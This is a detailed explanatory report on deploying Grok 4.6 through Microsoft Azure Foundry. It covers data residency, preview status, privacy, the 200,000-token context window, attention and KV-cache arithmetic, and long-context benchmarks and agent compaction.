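Under Global Standard, Azure sends each request to wherever it has capacity. This gives customers more capacity than a single region could, but they can't choose the country where their requests are processed. If a German company creates its Foundry resource in Germany, Azure keeps any stored data there but may process prompts in the United States or Asia. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that its usual data protection commitments still apply. That may satisfy many companies, but not those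 whose rules or contracts forbid processing outside the EU.

In early May 2026, Microsoft offered Grok 4.1 Fast through Global Standard in 30 Azure regions, including ones in France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's documentation lists these as regions where a customer can create a deployment, but Azure doesn't necessarily run Grok in all of them. A data center outside France may process a request from a customer in Paris.

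A Data Zone deployment would solve the German company's problem by keeping its requests inside the EU. Microsoft announced this option for Grok 3 in 2025, at 10% above the global price, but hasn't announced it for Grok 4.6. For American government users, Amazon's AWS routes Grok 4.6 requests only between its two US government regions.

#### Reserved capacity

With provisioned throughput, a customer reserves a fixed amount of processing capacity, measured in provisioned throughput units (PTUs). Other customers can't use that capacity, so response times are more predictable when Azure is busy. Provisioned throughput suits a product with steady, heavy traffic. A company that sends a few hundred contracts at the end of each month would pay for capacity that sits idle most of the time.

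It isn't clear whether customers can reserve capacity for Grok 4.6. The catalog card advertises PTUs, but in a passage about Direct from Azure models in general. Microsoft's *Empower enterprises to access top-tier models, deploy with confidence*, a product page from around the time of the launch, also lists Grok among the models that customers can buy with or without reserved capacity, and xAI's guide tells customers to choose between the two. The more specific evidence suggests that they can't reserve capacity. Microsoft's announcement gives a price only for Global Standard. In May, Microsoft's documentation listed only Global Standard for every Grok model in its main table, while some DeepSeek and Meta models also had a provisioned option.

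That documentation still showed Grok 3 as available the day after Microsoft retired it, but a specific list is better evidence than a general sales page. A company that needs guaranteed capacity should check that Foundry offers PTUs for Grok 4.6 before designing a product around them.

### What preview status means

Grok 4.6 is in public preview, and Azure previews normally come without a service-level agreement, so the guarantees Microsoft advertises for Direct from Azure models probably don't cover it yet. If the model is unavailable for a day, the customer may have no right to compensation.

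Microsoft also advises against using preview versions of OpenAI's models in production (software that a business or its customers depend on). It reserves the right to move customers from a preview version to a newer one. Even an improved model can break software that relied on how the old one behaved, such as always writing dates in the same format. It is uncertain whether Microsoft would replace a preview version of Grok in the same way, but the reasons for caution apply equally to Grok.

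Microsoft is less cautious in its marketing. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows*, the company described Grok 4.3 as production-ready while releasing it as a preview. Moneypenny promoted Foundry's "production deployments" in the post that announced the preview of Grok 4.20. A model's formal status matters more than these descriptions to a customer deciding how far to rely on it, because the contract depends on that status.

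A sensible use of Grok 4.6 during the preview would be a trial, or a task where a person checks the results and another model can take over. The manufacturer could let Grok mark unusual clauses for its lawyers. Letting Grok approve contracts automatically would be riskier, and close to a use that Microsoft advises against on the catalog card: making legal, medical or financial decisions without human oversight.

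### Who can see the prompts

According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, SpaceXAI can't see what Foundry customers send to Grok or what the model answers. Microsoft runs Direct from Azure models, the class that includes Grok 4.6, in its own Azure environment, with no connection to services the developers operate. The developers may not use customers' text to improve their models, and Microsoft promises not to train generative foundation models on it without the customer's permission. These rules cover the whole class, although the documentation uses OpenAI as its example and doesn't mention SpaceXAI.

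This protection may not cover the model's use of tools. Windows Report wrote that Grok 4.3 on Foundry could search the web and X, SpaceXAI's sister company. If a model bases a search on a confidential document, whoever runs the search engine may learn something about the document. Microsoft's card for Grok 4.6 mentions tool use but not these searches, so a customer with sensitive data should check which tools are switched on.

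#### What Microsoft stores

Grok 4.6 stores no data between requests, but Azure may. Customers can use the model through two APIs. With Chat Completions, the customer's software normally stores the conversation and resends it with each request. The Responses API can store the conversation on Azure, which is convenient for long agent runs. Azure also stores files that customers upload for certain features. It encrypts this data and keeps it in the geography of the customer's resource, and the customer can delete it at any time. Preview models may not meet all of these conditions.

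Microsoft also monitors use of its models for abuse. Automated systems look for signs of a recurring problem and, if they find any, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Other AI models review the sample first and don't store it. If Microsoft wants a person to review the text, Azure puts it in a separate store in the customer's geography, where authorized Microsoft employees can read it. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees also work there. Microsoft's privacy documentation doesn't give the number of days Microsoft keeps this text.

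Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, may not be able to let outsiders read their documents. Microsoft lets certain customers apply for an exemption from human review and the storage that goes with it. Approved customers can confirm the exemption in the Azure portal, where `ContentLogging` should be set to `false`. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can restrict the account if it finds signs of serious abuse.

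These rules apply to finished products. Microsoft notes that previews may have different privacy practices, particularly for abuse monitoring, and doesn't say in its general documentation whether Grok 4.6 is an exception. A company with strict requirements would want Microsoft to answer that in writing.

#### Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The rules for Foundry don't automatically apply to Grok in Microsoft's other products. In September, Microsoft began adding Grok models to Copilot, its AI assistant, in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. SpaceXAI is a subprocessor there, an outside company that processes customers' data on Microsoft's behalf (Shintaku, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*). SpaceXAI doesn't have this role in Foundry. Microsoft's data protection commitments still apply in Copilot.

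Microsoft is also more cautious with the Copilot version in other ways. It is off by default and open only to customers in an early-access program called Frontier. *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) reports that Microsoft isn't offering it in the EU, the UK or the countries of the European Free Trade Association during the preview. A company in London could therefore lack Grok in Word while its developers use a Grok model through Azure.

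### The listing in December 2026

As far as public information shows, Grok 4.6 is still in preview on Foundry. The catalog card listed it as a preview on 29 August, and Microsoft had not announced general availability by early December. It had not announced Grok 4.7 either, so Grok 4.6 is probably still the newest Grok that Azure customers can rent.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because Microsoft can change a model's status without a blog post and doesn't update all its pages at the same time. For instance, its retirement schedule still left out Grok 4.3 on 9 June, weeks after the model entered the catalog. Customers can see the current status of Grok 4.6 on its card in Foundry.

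A preview of more than three months would be normal for Grok. Grok 4 took five months to become generally available, and Grok 4.1 Fast took up to about three. By contrast, Microsoft (2026) announced OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as generally available in Foundry on 17 November, within days of their release.

Microsoft hasn't announced a retirement date for Grok 4.6 either. While Grok 4.20 was still in preview, Microsoft set its retirement date for almost exactly a year after launch. If it treats Grok 4.6 the same way, the model will leave Foundry around August 2027. Microsoft might replace it sooner with Grok 4.7 or a later version. Microsoft's general policy is to notify customers before a model retires and give them time to test a replacement, so the manufacturer should get some warning before its contract checks stop working.

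## Whether Foundry customers get 500,000 tokens or 200,000

Customers who use Grok 4.6 through Foundry probably get a context window of 200,000 tokens. SpaceXAI's API documentation lists 500,000 tokens for SpaceXAI's own service. But Microsoft runs the Foundry version on Azure, and its catalog card lists the lower figure once in the "Quick facts" and once among the model's capabilities, as "support for up to 200,000 tokens". Neither company has explained the difference.

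SpaceXAI's instructions support relying on the card. In its 26 August post, the company refers readers to its setup guide for deployment details, where it advises them to check the specific model's card for the current context window.

### How far to trust the card

The card showed 200,000 tokens on 29 August, three days after the launch. Microsoft may have raised the limit since, but it doesn't seem to have announced a larger window, and no customer seems to have published a test. Microsoft's documentation lists limits as of 2 May, so it doesn't cover Grok 4.6.

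The 200,000 figure could also be a mistake by Microsoft, whose pages sometimes disagree. In June, the card for Grok 4.20 listed the model as generally available while the retirement schedule still listed it as a preview. The easiest mistake would have been to copy the window from the card for Grok 4.3, which is also 200,000 tokens. But whoever wrote the new card changed the output limit from 8,192 tokens to 128,000, and probably checked the window at the same time.

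Rounding and unit conversion can explain some conflicting token limits, but not the difference between 500,000 and 200,000. For example, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the card for that model, lists 256,000 tokens, while Microsoft's documentation from May lists 262,000. These are almost certainly the same limit, since programmers often use "K" for 1,024, and 256 × 1,024 is 262,144.

In its September 2025 launch post for Grok 4, Microsoft advertised a 128K window, half of what the card listed. Here too, the documentation from May 2026 agrees with the card rather than the announcement.

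Lists kept by other companies are much less helpful. *Azure AI Foundry (Legacy) API*, a page from the model reseller LLM Gateway, gives Grok 4.3 a window of 20,000 tokens on Azure and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 million. The 20,000 looks like 200,000 with a zero missing, and the 2 million looks like the developer's figure copied over.

### Smaller windows for earlier versions

Microsoft has given Foundry customers less than the developer's full window for at least three earlier versions of Grok.

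| Version | Developer's window | Window on Foundry | Output limit on Foundry | Date of Foundry card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,000,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 3 June 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1,000,000 | 262,000 | 8,192 | 1 June 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 8,192 | 21 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 128,000 | 29 August 2026 |

The Foundry figures come from Microsoft's cards *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, and from its card for Grok 4.6. The sources for the developer's figures are more varied. SpaceXAI's documentation confirms the figure for Grok 4.6, and xAI's *grok-4.20-0309-reasoning* confirms the one for Grok 4.20, as of 8 September. The 1 million for Grok 4.3 comes from *xAI* (2026), a listing by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and AWS gives the same number for its own version.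 The 2 million for Grok 4.1 Fast is the least well supported figure in the table, as it comes from Sim's *xAI models*, a list kept by the makers of a tool for building agents.

Grok 4.3 is the most useful comparison. Microsoft announced it in May with a 200,000-token window, and the card still listed that figure on 21 September. Microsoft therefore kept the limit for at least four months, even though Amazon offered the same model with a million tokens. Nothing suggests that Microsoft treated Grok 4.6 differently.

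Customers who move from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.6 on Foundry therefore get no more room for their documents, but they can get much longer answers. The old output limit was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, and the new one is almost 16 times as high.

### One model, several windows

The size of a context window depends on the deployment as well as the model, because a host can set a lower limit for some customers than for others.

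Microsoft openly offers GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with different context windows depending on the type of deployment. Its documentation lists a window of 1,047,576 tokens, but only 300,000 for "standard & provisioned managed deployments" and 128,000 for batch deployments, which process large files of requests that don't need a quick reply.

GPT-4.1 is an imperfect precedent because Microsoft sells Grok 4.6 through Global Standard, and it isn't clear whether "standard" in the GPT-4.1 entry covers that type or only deployments tied to one region. The entry shows that Microsoft sets context windows by deployment, but the table of earlier Grok versions is better evidence that it does so for Grok under Global Standard.

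On Microsoft's support forum, a customer posting as JP (2025) reported running into such a limit when Azure rejected a request to one of Meta's Llama models. Meta gave the model's context window as 128K tokens, but Azure's error message gave the maximum as 8,192, a sixteenth of that.

Grok 4.6 on Foundry might accept somewhat more than 200,000 tokens in practice, because a number in Microsoft's documentation can be the amount a customer can count on rather than a hard limit. For example, Microsoft lists a 200,000-token window for its model router, a service that picks a model for each request, but notes that a longer request succeeds if the router picks a model with a larger window. Microsoft hasn't promised the extra capacity for Grok 4.6, so a company would be unwise to build a product that depends on it.

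### Possible reasons for the lower limit

Microsoft hasn't explained the limit, but the most obvious guess is that it saves memory. Longer prompts take up more memory on the chips, so a machine that accepts 500,000-token requests can serve fewer customers at once.

Azure can handle long prompts. Microsoft offers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through Global Standard with a window of 1,050,000 tokens. If memory is the problem, the cause is either the machines Microsoft has set aside for Grok or the software it uses to run Grok on them.

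Microsoft may also want to gauge demand before it commits more machines to a preview. It seems to have been similarly cautious with its first Grok model, for which the model card *Grok 3* lists a window of "up to 16k tokens (131K coming soon)". The Grok 4.6 card has no such promise.

Price is a third possible reason for a 200,000-token limit. SpaceXAI doubles its prices once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, while Microsoft has published only the lower rate. The limit could let Microsoft keep a single price without undercutting SpaceXAI on long prompts. The matching figures are some evidence for this, but Grok 4.20 doesn't fit the pattern. xAI also charges a different rate for that model above 200,000 tokens, yet Moneypenny announced it with one price, and the model's card lists a window of 262,000 tokens.

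Limited capacity seems the most likely explanation, because it would account for all four versions in the table. The price step may have influenced the exact number.

### A code repository that fits only one window

For many customers the difference won't matter. With a 200,000-token window, the manufacturer that checks supplier contracts could send about 300 pages at once, and few contracts are that long.

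Code, however, can exceed the smaller window. Suppose a software company wants Grok to find every place where a program handles customers' payment data. The program's repository (its full set of source files) is 300,000 tokens, or about 30,000 lines at ten tokens per line. It fits in the window on SpaceXAI's API with 200,000 tokens to spare, but the repository alone is 100,000 tokens too long for the window on Foundry.

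Microsoft suggested this kind of use in its Grok 4 post, which proposed giving the model a whole code repository. Only small repositories would have fit in the 128K-token context window Microsoft advertised at the time.

Azure should reject the company's request with an error, so the company would at least find out about the problem immediately. Microsoft's documentation has an example of this error for GPT-4.1, which includes the code `context_length_exceeded`, the maximum of 300,000 tokens and the 350,564 tokens the customer sent.

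A coding agent opens only the files it needs, so it may stay within the context window for a while, but a long enough run will still fill it.

### Whether the answer uses up the window

The company also has to leave room for Grok's answer if the answer counts toward the window. In that case the limit is

prompt tokens + answer tokens ≤ 200,000.

In a 200,000-token window, an answer of the full 128,000 tokens would leave 72,000 for the prompt. That is roughly 50,000 to 58,000 English words, or less than a quarter of the repository. On a service with the same output limit and a 500,000-token window, the prompt could be 372,000 tokens.

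The model's answer very probably counts toward the context window. Microsoft describes the 400,000-token window of OpenAI's GPT-5 models as 272,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output. Oracle also hosts Grok, and its documentation, *xAI Grok 4.3*, defines the million-token window as the maximum for prompt and response together. In the Llama case, Azure added the 111,089 tokens in the messages to the 2,048 in the answer and compared the total with its limit.

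Microsoft's documentation for Grok is less clear. In May it listed separate limits for input and output, which could mean that the prompt alone may fill the window. For Grok 4.1 Fast, both limits were 128,000 tokens, so if Azure always reserved the full output limit, customers would have no room for a prompt. The prompt and answer therefore probably share one window, and the output limit caps only the answer. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this for Grok 4.6.

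In the Llama error, the 2,048 tokens were the length JP had allowed for the answer, and Azure counted them before the model had written anything. If Foundry treats Grok 4.6 the same way, a program that always allows 128,000 tokens for the answer could have any prompt above 72,000 tokens rejected, even if the answer would have been one line. Developers can avoid this by setting `max_output_tokens` to a realistic length. The examples in xAI's guide use between 600 and 1,500 tokens. That suits short replies but not a hard problem on the xhigh setting, because the model's reasoning normally counts as output too, and the model could run out of tokens before it finishes.

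### How a customer could test the limit

An Azure customer can find out which limit applies in an afternoon, using a long text with a known number of tokens. The easiest way to get one is to send Grok a long document and read the input token count returned with the answer. If the document is 50,000 tokens long, three copies make 150,000, which is below the smaller limit, and five make 250,000, which is above it.

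The customer should put one code word at the very beginning of the text and another at the very end, ask Grok to repeat both, and allow only a short answer. (With reasoning switched to low, a few thousand tokens should be plenty.) Then it can send increasingly long versions:

| Copies | Prompt tokens | Expected with a 200,000 limit | Expected with a 500,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150,000 | Accepted | Accepted |
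| 5 | 250,000 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 9 | 450,000 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 11 | 550,000 | Rejected | Rejected |

Some software shortens an overlong prompt without warning instead of rejecting it, so a request can appear to succeed when the model received only part of the prompt. The code words help detect this, because the model would then probably miss one of them. The four requests total 1.4 million tokens, which would cost about $2.80 at the input price in the announcement Argon Systems reposted, assuming Microsoft charges no more for long prompts.

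To find out whether the answer counts toward the limit, the customer can send the 150,000-token version twice, allowing 10,000 tokens for the answer the first time and 100,000 the second. If Azure rejects only the second request, the answer counts.

An error on a very long prompt doesn't always reveal the context window, because the prompt may have exceeded the customer's per-minute quota instead. How much detail the error gives can also depend on the API. When customers sent GPT-4.1 tool descriptions that were too long, Chat Completions returned an error with the exact limit, while the Responses API returned only a general server error. Grok 4.6 supports both APIs, so Chat Completions is the better one to try first.

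The result applies to one deployment on one day. Microsoft can change the limit during the preview, so a company that depends on long prompts should rerun the test from time to time.

### Working within 200,000 tokens

If the limit is 200,000 tokens, the software company can split its repository across several requests. If it reserves 10,000 tokens in each request for instructions and 20,000 for the answer, 170,000 are left for code, and two requests are enough. If it reserves enough for the longest possible answer, only 62,000 are left, and it needs five requests.

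If the company splits the code in two, Grok processes every line but can't trace connections between the halves. For example, a function in the first half may pass a card number to a function in the second, where nothing in the code shows that the value is a card number. The company could ask Grok to list the functions in each half and the data they exchange, then send both lists in a third request and have it trace the payment data across them. Grok would still miss any connection that the lists left out.

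The alternative is retrieval, in which software sends only the relevant parts of the repository. It first splits the code into, for example, 300 pieces of 1,000 tokens. An embedding model then turns each piece into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for pieces that have similar meanings. Azure's text-embedding-3-large, for example, produces 3,072 numbers per piece and accepts at most 8,192 tokens at a time. When someone asks a question, the software converts it into numbers the same way, finds the 30 pieces that match best, and sends them to Grok with the question. The prompt is then about 30,000 tokens instead of 300,000.

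Microsoft has a template for this called GPT-RAG (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but Microsoft's *Azure Direct Models* explains how to switch it to other models that Microsoft sells directly, including Grok. The company using the template would still have to maintain the system, since it must convert the affected pieces again whenever the code changes.

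Retrieval works well for a question like "Where do we calculate sales tax?", because the answer is in one or two places. It is much riskier for finding all the code that handles the payment data. If 35 pieces of code handle it and the software retrieves 30, Grok can't report the other five, and its answer will look just as complete. For a security review, the company would do better to split the repository or use a host that accepts all of it at once, such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS lists Grok 4.6 with the full 500,000 tokens.

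## How models process very long prompts

A 500,000-token prompt is two and a half times as long as the 200,000 tokens Microsoft lists for Foundry. In a standard model design, it takes about five times as much computation to process as a 200,000-token prompt, and a model that accepts the longer prompt may still overlook much of it.

### Attention and the first pass

Large language models use a calculation called attention to relate distant parts of a text. Suppose the line `charge(card)` comes near the end of a long program. To predict what follows, the model needs information from the line that set `card`, which may be thousands of lines earlier.

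In each of its layers, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that point in the text. The key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value carries the information itself. To process a token, the model multiplies its query *q*, entry by entry, with the key *k* of each token so far and adds up the products. A large total means a good match. The model then converts the totals into weights that add up to 1:

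weight of token *i* = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In the example, a well-trained model gives a large weight to the line that set `card`, so information from that line reaches the end of the program in one step.

With full attention, the model compares each token with itself and with every token before it. A prompt of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 20 billion for 200,000 tokens and 125 billion for 500,000. Each layer of the model has several parallel units called heads, and every head repeats all of these comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model whose design Meta has published, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it makes each comparison 5,120 times.

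Computation outside attention grows only in proportion to the length of the text. By a rough count of additions and multiplications, attention accounts for about two thirds of the computation in Llama 3.1 70B at 200,000 tokens and more than four fifths at 500,000, while the total rises about fivefold from the shorter length to the longer.

Most of this work happens in a first pass over the prompt, called prefill. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process many tokens at once, but it can't begin its answer until the pass is complete. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) reports that the response time of Llama 3.1 70B rose by about 720% as prompts grew to 15,000 words, only about a tenth of Foundry's context window.

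SpaceXAI hasn't published the design of Grok 4.6. According to its model card, Grok tried to speed up "FMHA", which usually stands for fused multi-head attention, in the company's chat software. So Grok very probably uses attention, but SpaceXAI may restrict it in some layers, which would reduce the number of comparisons.

### The memory a long prompt takes up

After the first pass, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them at every step would be extremely wasteful, so the host's software keeps them in the chips' memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

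2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. Meta designed the model for about 128,000 tokens, but the same arithmetic gives about 66 GB for a prompt of 200,000 tokens and 164 GB for one of 500,000. The 164 GB cache is bigger than the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB.

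All customers can share one copy of the model, but each request needs its own cache. For example, a server with eight 80 GB chips has about 500 GB free once the model is loaded, which is enough for seven simultaneous requests of 200,000 tokens but only three of 500,000. If Microsoft limited Grok's context window to save memory, it was probably so that each server could handle more requests at once.

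Developers have found several ways to make the cache smaller. The table shows some of them applied to Llama 3.1 70B and also includes DeepSeek-V3, another model with a published design.

| Design | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B if all 64 heads had their own keys and values | 524 GB | 1,311 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B as Meta built it, with 8 key-value heads | 66 GB | 164 GB |
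| The same, with numbers stored in 8 bits | 33 GB | 82 GB |
| The same in 16 bits, with 60 of the 80 layers keeping only the last 4,096 tokens | 17 GB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, with compressed keys and values | 14 GB | 35 GB |

Meta had already made the biggest cut to Llama's key-value cache by having each group of eight attention heads share one set of keys and values, a method called grouped-query attention. Storing the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the remaining cache but makes them less precise.

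In the fourth design, most layers use a sliding window, so they can draw only on recent tokens, and the remaining layers have to carry information across longer distances. The sliding window also reduces the number of comparisons, which storing smaller numbers doesn't do. DeepSeek's models store one short list of numbers per token in each layer, from which they can work out the keys and values for all their heads. Some other designs replace most of the cache with a memory of fixed size, so the model has to fit more text into the same space as the prompt grows.

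DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but needs about a fifth of the cache. The "1.5T" in SpaceXAI's description of Grok therefore doesn't indicate how much memory a long prompt uses on Azure.

A host can also keep a cache after it has sent the answer. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model can skip the first pass for that part, and hosts usually charge less for those tokens. The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. A customer who puts the current time at the top of each prompt therefore loses the discount, but can avoid this by moving the time to the end.

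### Tests that hide one fact

None of this guarantees that the model will use a long prompt well. The oldest common test of long-prompt use is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts an unrelated fact into a long text and asks the model about it, varying the text's length and the fact's position.

Recent models do so well on the basic version that *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes it as largely saturated. It is also easier than it looks. Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, notes in its work on "context rot" (the loss of accuracy as prompts get longer) that the original question and needle share words. If the hidden sentence is "The pump's warranty lasts 18 months" and the question is how long the pump's warranty lasts, a model can succeed by matching words.

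NoLiMa, a 2025 test, removes this shortcut by using needles that share as few words as possible with the question. For example, the text might mention that a supplier keeps a dachshund, while the question asks which supplier has a dog. *Beyond Reward Engineering* cites NoLiMa and other work and concludes that models still rely heavily on matching words. A model is therefore more likely to find the right passage in a long contract if the question uses the contract's own terms.

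A longer prompt can also lower a model's accuracy even when the model can find the information it needs. *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, although all the relevant information was still there. That range is too wide to predict much about any particular model, but customers can't assume that extra text is harmless.

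### Tests with several similar items

Real documents often contain many similar passages, such as ten versions of one clause. The MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test imitates this with a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for poems, essays and other texts. In the eight-needle version, the user makes the same request eight times, and the model has to reproduce a specific answer, such as the third.

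The newest models do much better on this test than earlier ones. The table combines scores from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model that came out in September.

| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
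| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the range that includes Grok's full window. Willison (2026) suggested in his blog post *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long prompts. That seems right for finding a passage that the user can describe exactly.

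Finding a passage is harder when the model has to check each candidate. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of about 26,000 made-up words, roughly 128,000 tokens long. The model had to find the five consecutive words that were in alphabetical order. In a harder version, they added eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for two swapped neighboring words in the middle. They tested each model on 100 lists per version.

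| Model, on high reasoning | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys next to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Eight decoys in 26,000 words reduced Opus 4.6's performance from near perfect to near zero, and placing the decoys next to the answer restored it completely. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted words stands out, so the model can go to that region and compare the candidates there.

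The number of items to search mattered as well as the number of tokens. When the researchers used shorter words, so that 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 dropped from 92% to 10%. (It had a much larger allowance for its answer in this comparison than in the table.)

These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary documents. Most failures happened because the model ran out of its 16,000 output tokens, and GPT-5.4 improved with a higher limit, although it never did as well with decoys as without them. The decoys also hurt performance much less in lists of words from real documents, some as long as 365,000 tokens, where Opus 4.6 fell only from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a few lines to check the order. The models are also at least one generation old.

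Still, the effect of clustering suggests that customers may get better answers by putting the relevant passages together. To compare the payment terms in forty supplier contracts, for example, the manufacturer could copy the forty clauses into one place instead of sending the full contracts one after another.

### Tests that need the whole text

Many tasks require a model to use more than one passage of the prompt. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) classifies tasks by how the work grows with the length of the prompt. Looking up one fact takes a fixed amount of work, apart from the search. Labeling every entry in a list and counting the labels takes work proportional to the length. Comparing every entry with every other takes work proportional to the square of the length. Checking a contract for clauses that contradict each other is in this last group, because 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs.

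*LEAPS* (2026) compares how different abilities change as prompts grow from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly stable, but state tracking got steadily worse. State tracking means following something that changes over the course of a text, such as a bank balance over hundreds of transactions. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, because strong models could use the extra examples, and then declined.

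In another test, Graphwalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points and must trace routes through them. A perfect score is 100, and the model loses points for missing correct answers and for adding wrong ones. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on one version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But the longer prompts contain larger networks, which would be harder to trace even for a model that handled length perfectly. Chroma raises this objection to such tests, and the objection applies to most tasks outside the constant group.

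A correct answer doesn't always show that the model used the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) notes that a model may answer from general knowledge or by luck, and its test requires the model to give the lines that support each answer. Customers can also ask for supporting lines, which makes answers much easier to check but doesn't help anyone notice what the model left out.

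### Results for Grok 4.6

Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests how well models reason over moderately long sets of documents, each totaling 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model has to combine information from several places in the documents and reason from it, as an office worker would (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Grok 4.6 scores 81.0%, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model, compared with 88.7% for the leader, Kimi K3.

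Grok does much worse on medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* is based on a test by Wisedocs, a company that processes medical documents for insurers. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes ten invented patients, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits totalling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis asks each model 60 unpublished questions, three times each. One of Wisedocs' sample questions is what drove the change in a patient's suitability for surgery over four consultations. To pass, an answer must cover the whole chain of reasoning and contain nothing that contradicts the records.

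Grok 4.6 passes 17.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer, and 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra, in second place. The best models rarely get facts wrong. They mostly fail by leaving out something important, which is the kind of error a reader is least likely to spot. The highest score for accuracy alone is 98.9%, while the highest for completeness is 64.8%.

Every prompt in both tests fits in Foundry's window, so these scores don't measure the value of the additional 300,000 tokens on other hosts. SpaceXAI's model card has no dedicated long-prompt test. Its closest test is SWE-Marathon, which covers very long coding jobs, but no single prompt there can be longer than the window, and an agent may fail because it writes bad code or manages its history badly.

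A company that plans to send Grok 400,000 tokens at a time should run its own comparison. It could write twenty questions with known answers about its code and ask each one twice, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole repository. Any drop in accuracy would then come from the additional text. Some questions should ask for every instance of something, because the leading models do worst on omissions.

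### How agents fill a window

An agent's software sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so the model processes far more text in total than the window holds. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the prompts total 4.1 million tokens by the time a 200,000-token window is full, and about 25 million for a 500,000-token window. Reusing the stored keys and values avoids most of the repeated computation, but the model still has to compare each new token with every token before it.

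Total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This probably explains why Claude Opus 5 used four times as much input as Grok 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' office projects, even though it took only about twice as many turns.

When the history gets too long, the simplest remedy is to delete the oldest steps. The more common one is compaction, in which a model summarizes the history and the agent continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), for instance, the software requests a summary when the remaining space falls below a threshold, then rebuilds the prompt from the summary and an exact copy of the last few steps.

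*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how two common rules for when to compact the prompt can fail. If the software waits until the window is nearly full, the agent may work for a long time with outdated or mistaken material in its prompt. If it compacts at fixed intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and erase details the agent is about to need. According to *Slipstream*, agent systems often compact well before the window is full because accuracy declines as the prompt grows. Systems that do this benefit less from a 500,000-token window than its size suggests.

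### What summaries lose

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on AppWorld, a test of agents completing tasks in simulated apps. The study limited the history to 4,096 tokens and ran 168 tasks twice with the Chinese model MiniMax-M3.

| How the agent handled its history | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 85.7% | 75.4% |
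| Summarized, best existing method | 71.4% | 60.3% |
| Summarized, the researchers' improved instructions | 77.1% | 63.5% |
| Deleted the oldest steps | 63.7% | 33.3% |

Lost facts are only part of the explanation, because an AppWorld agent can look up most information again. The agents also lost track of where they were in a task. After a summary, they were more likely to try actions the apps rejected, repeat steps they had already taken, or continue after finishing the task. In one experiment with an even smaller limit, the researchers paused agents at the point where they should have ended the task. Agents with the full history ended it 66.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for agents with a summary.

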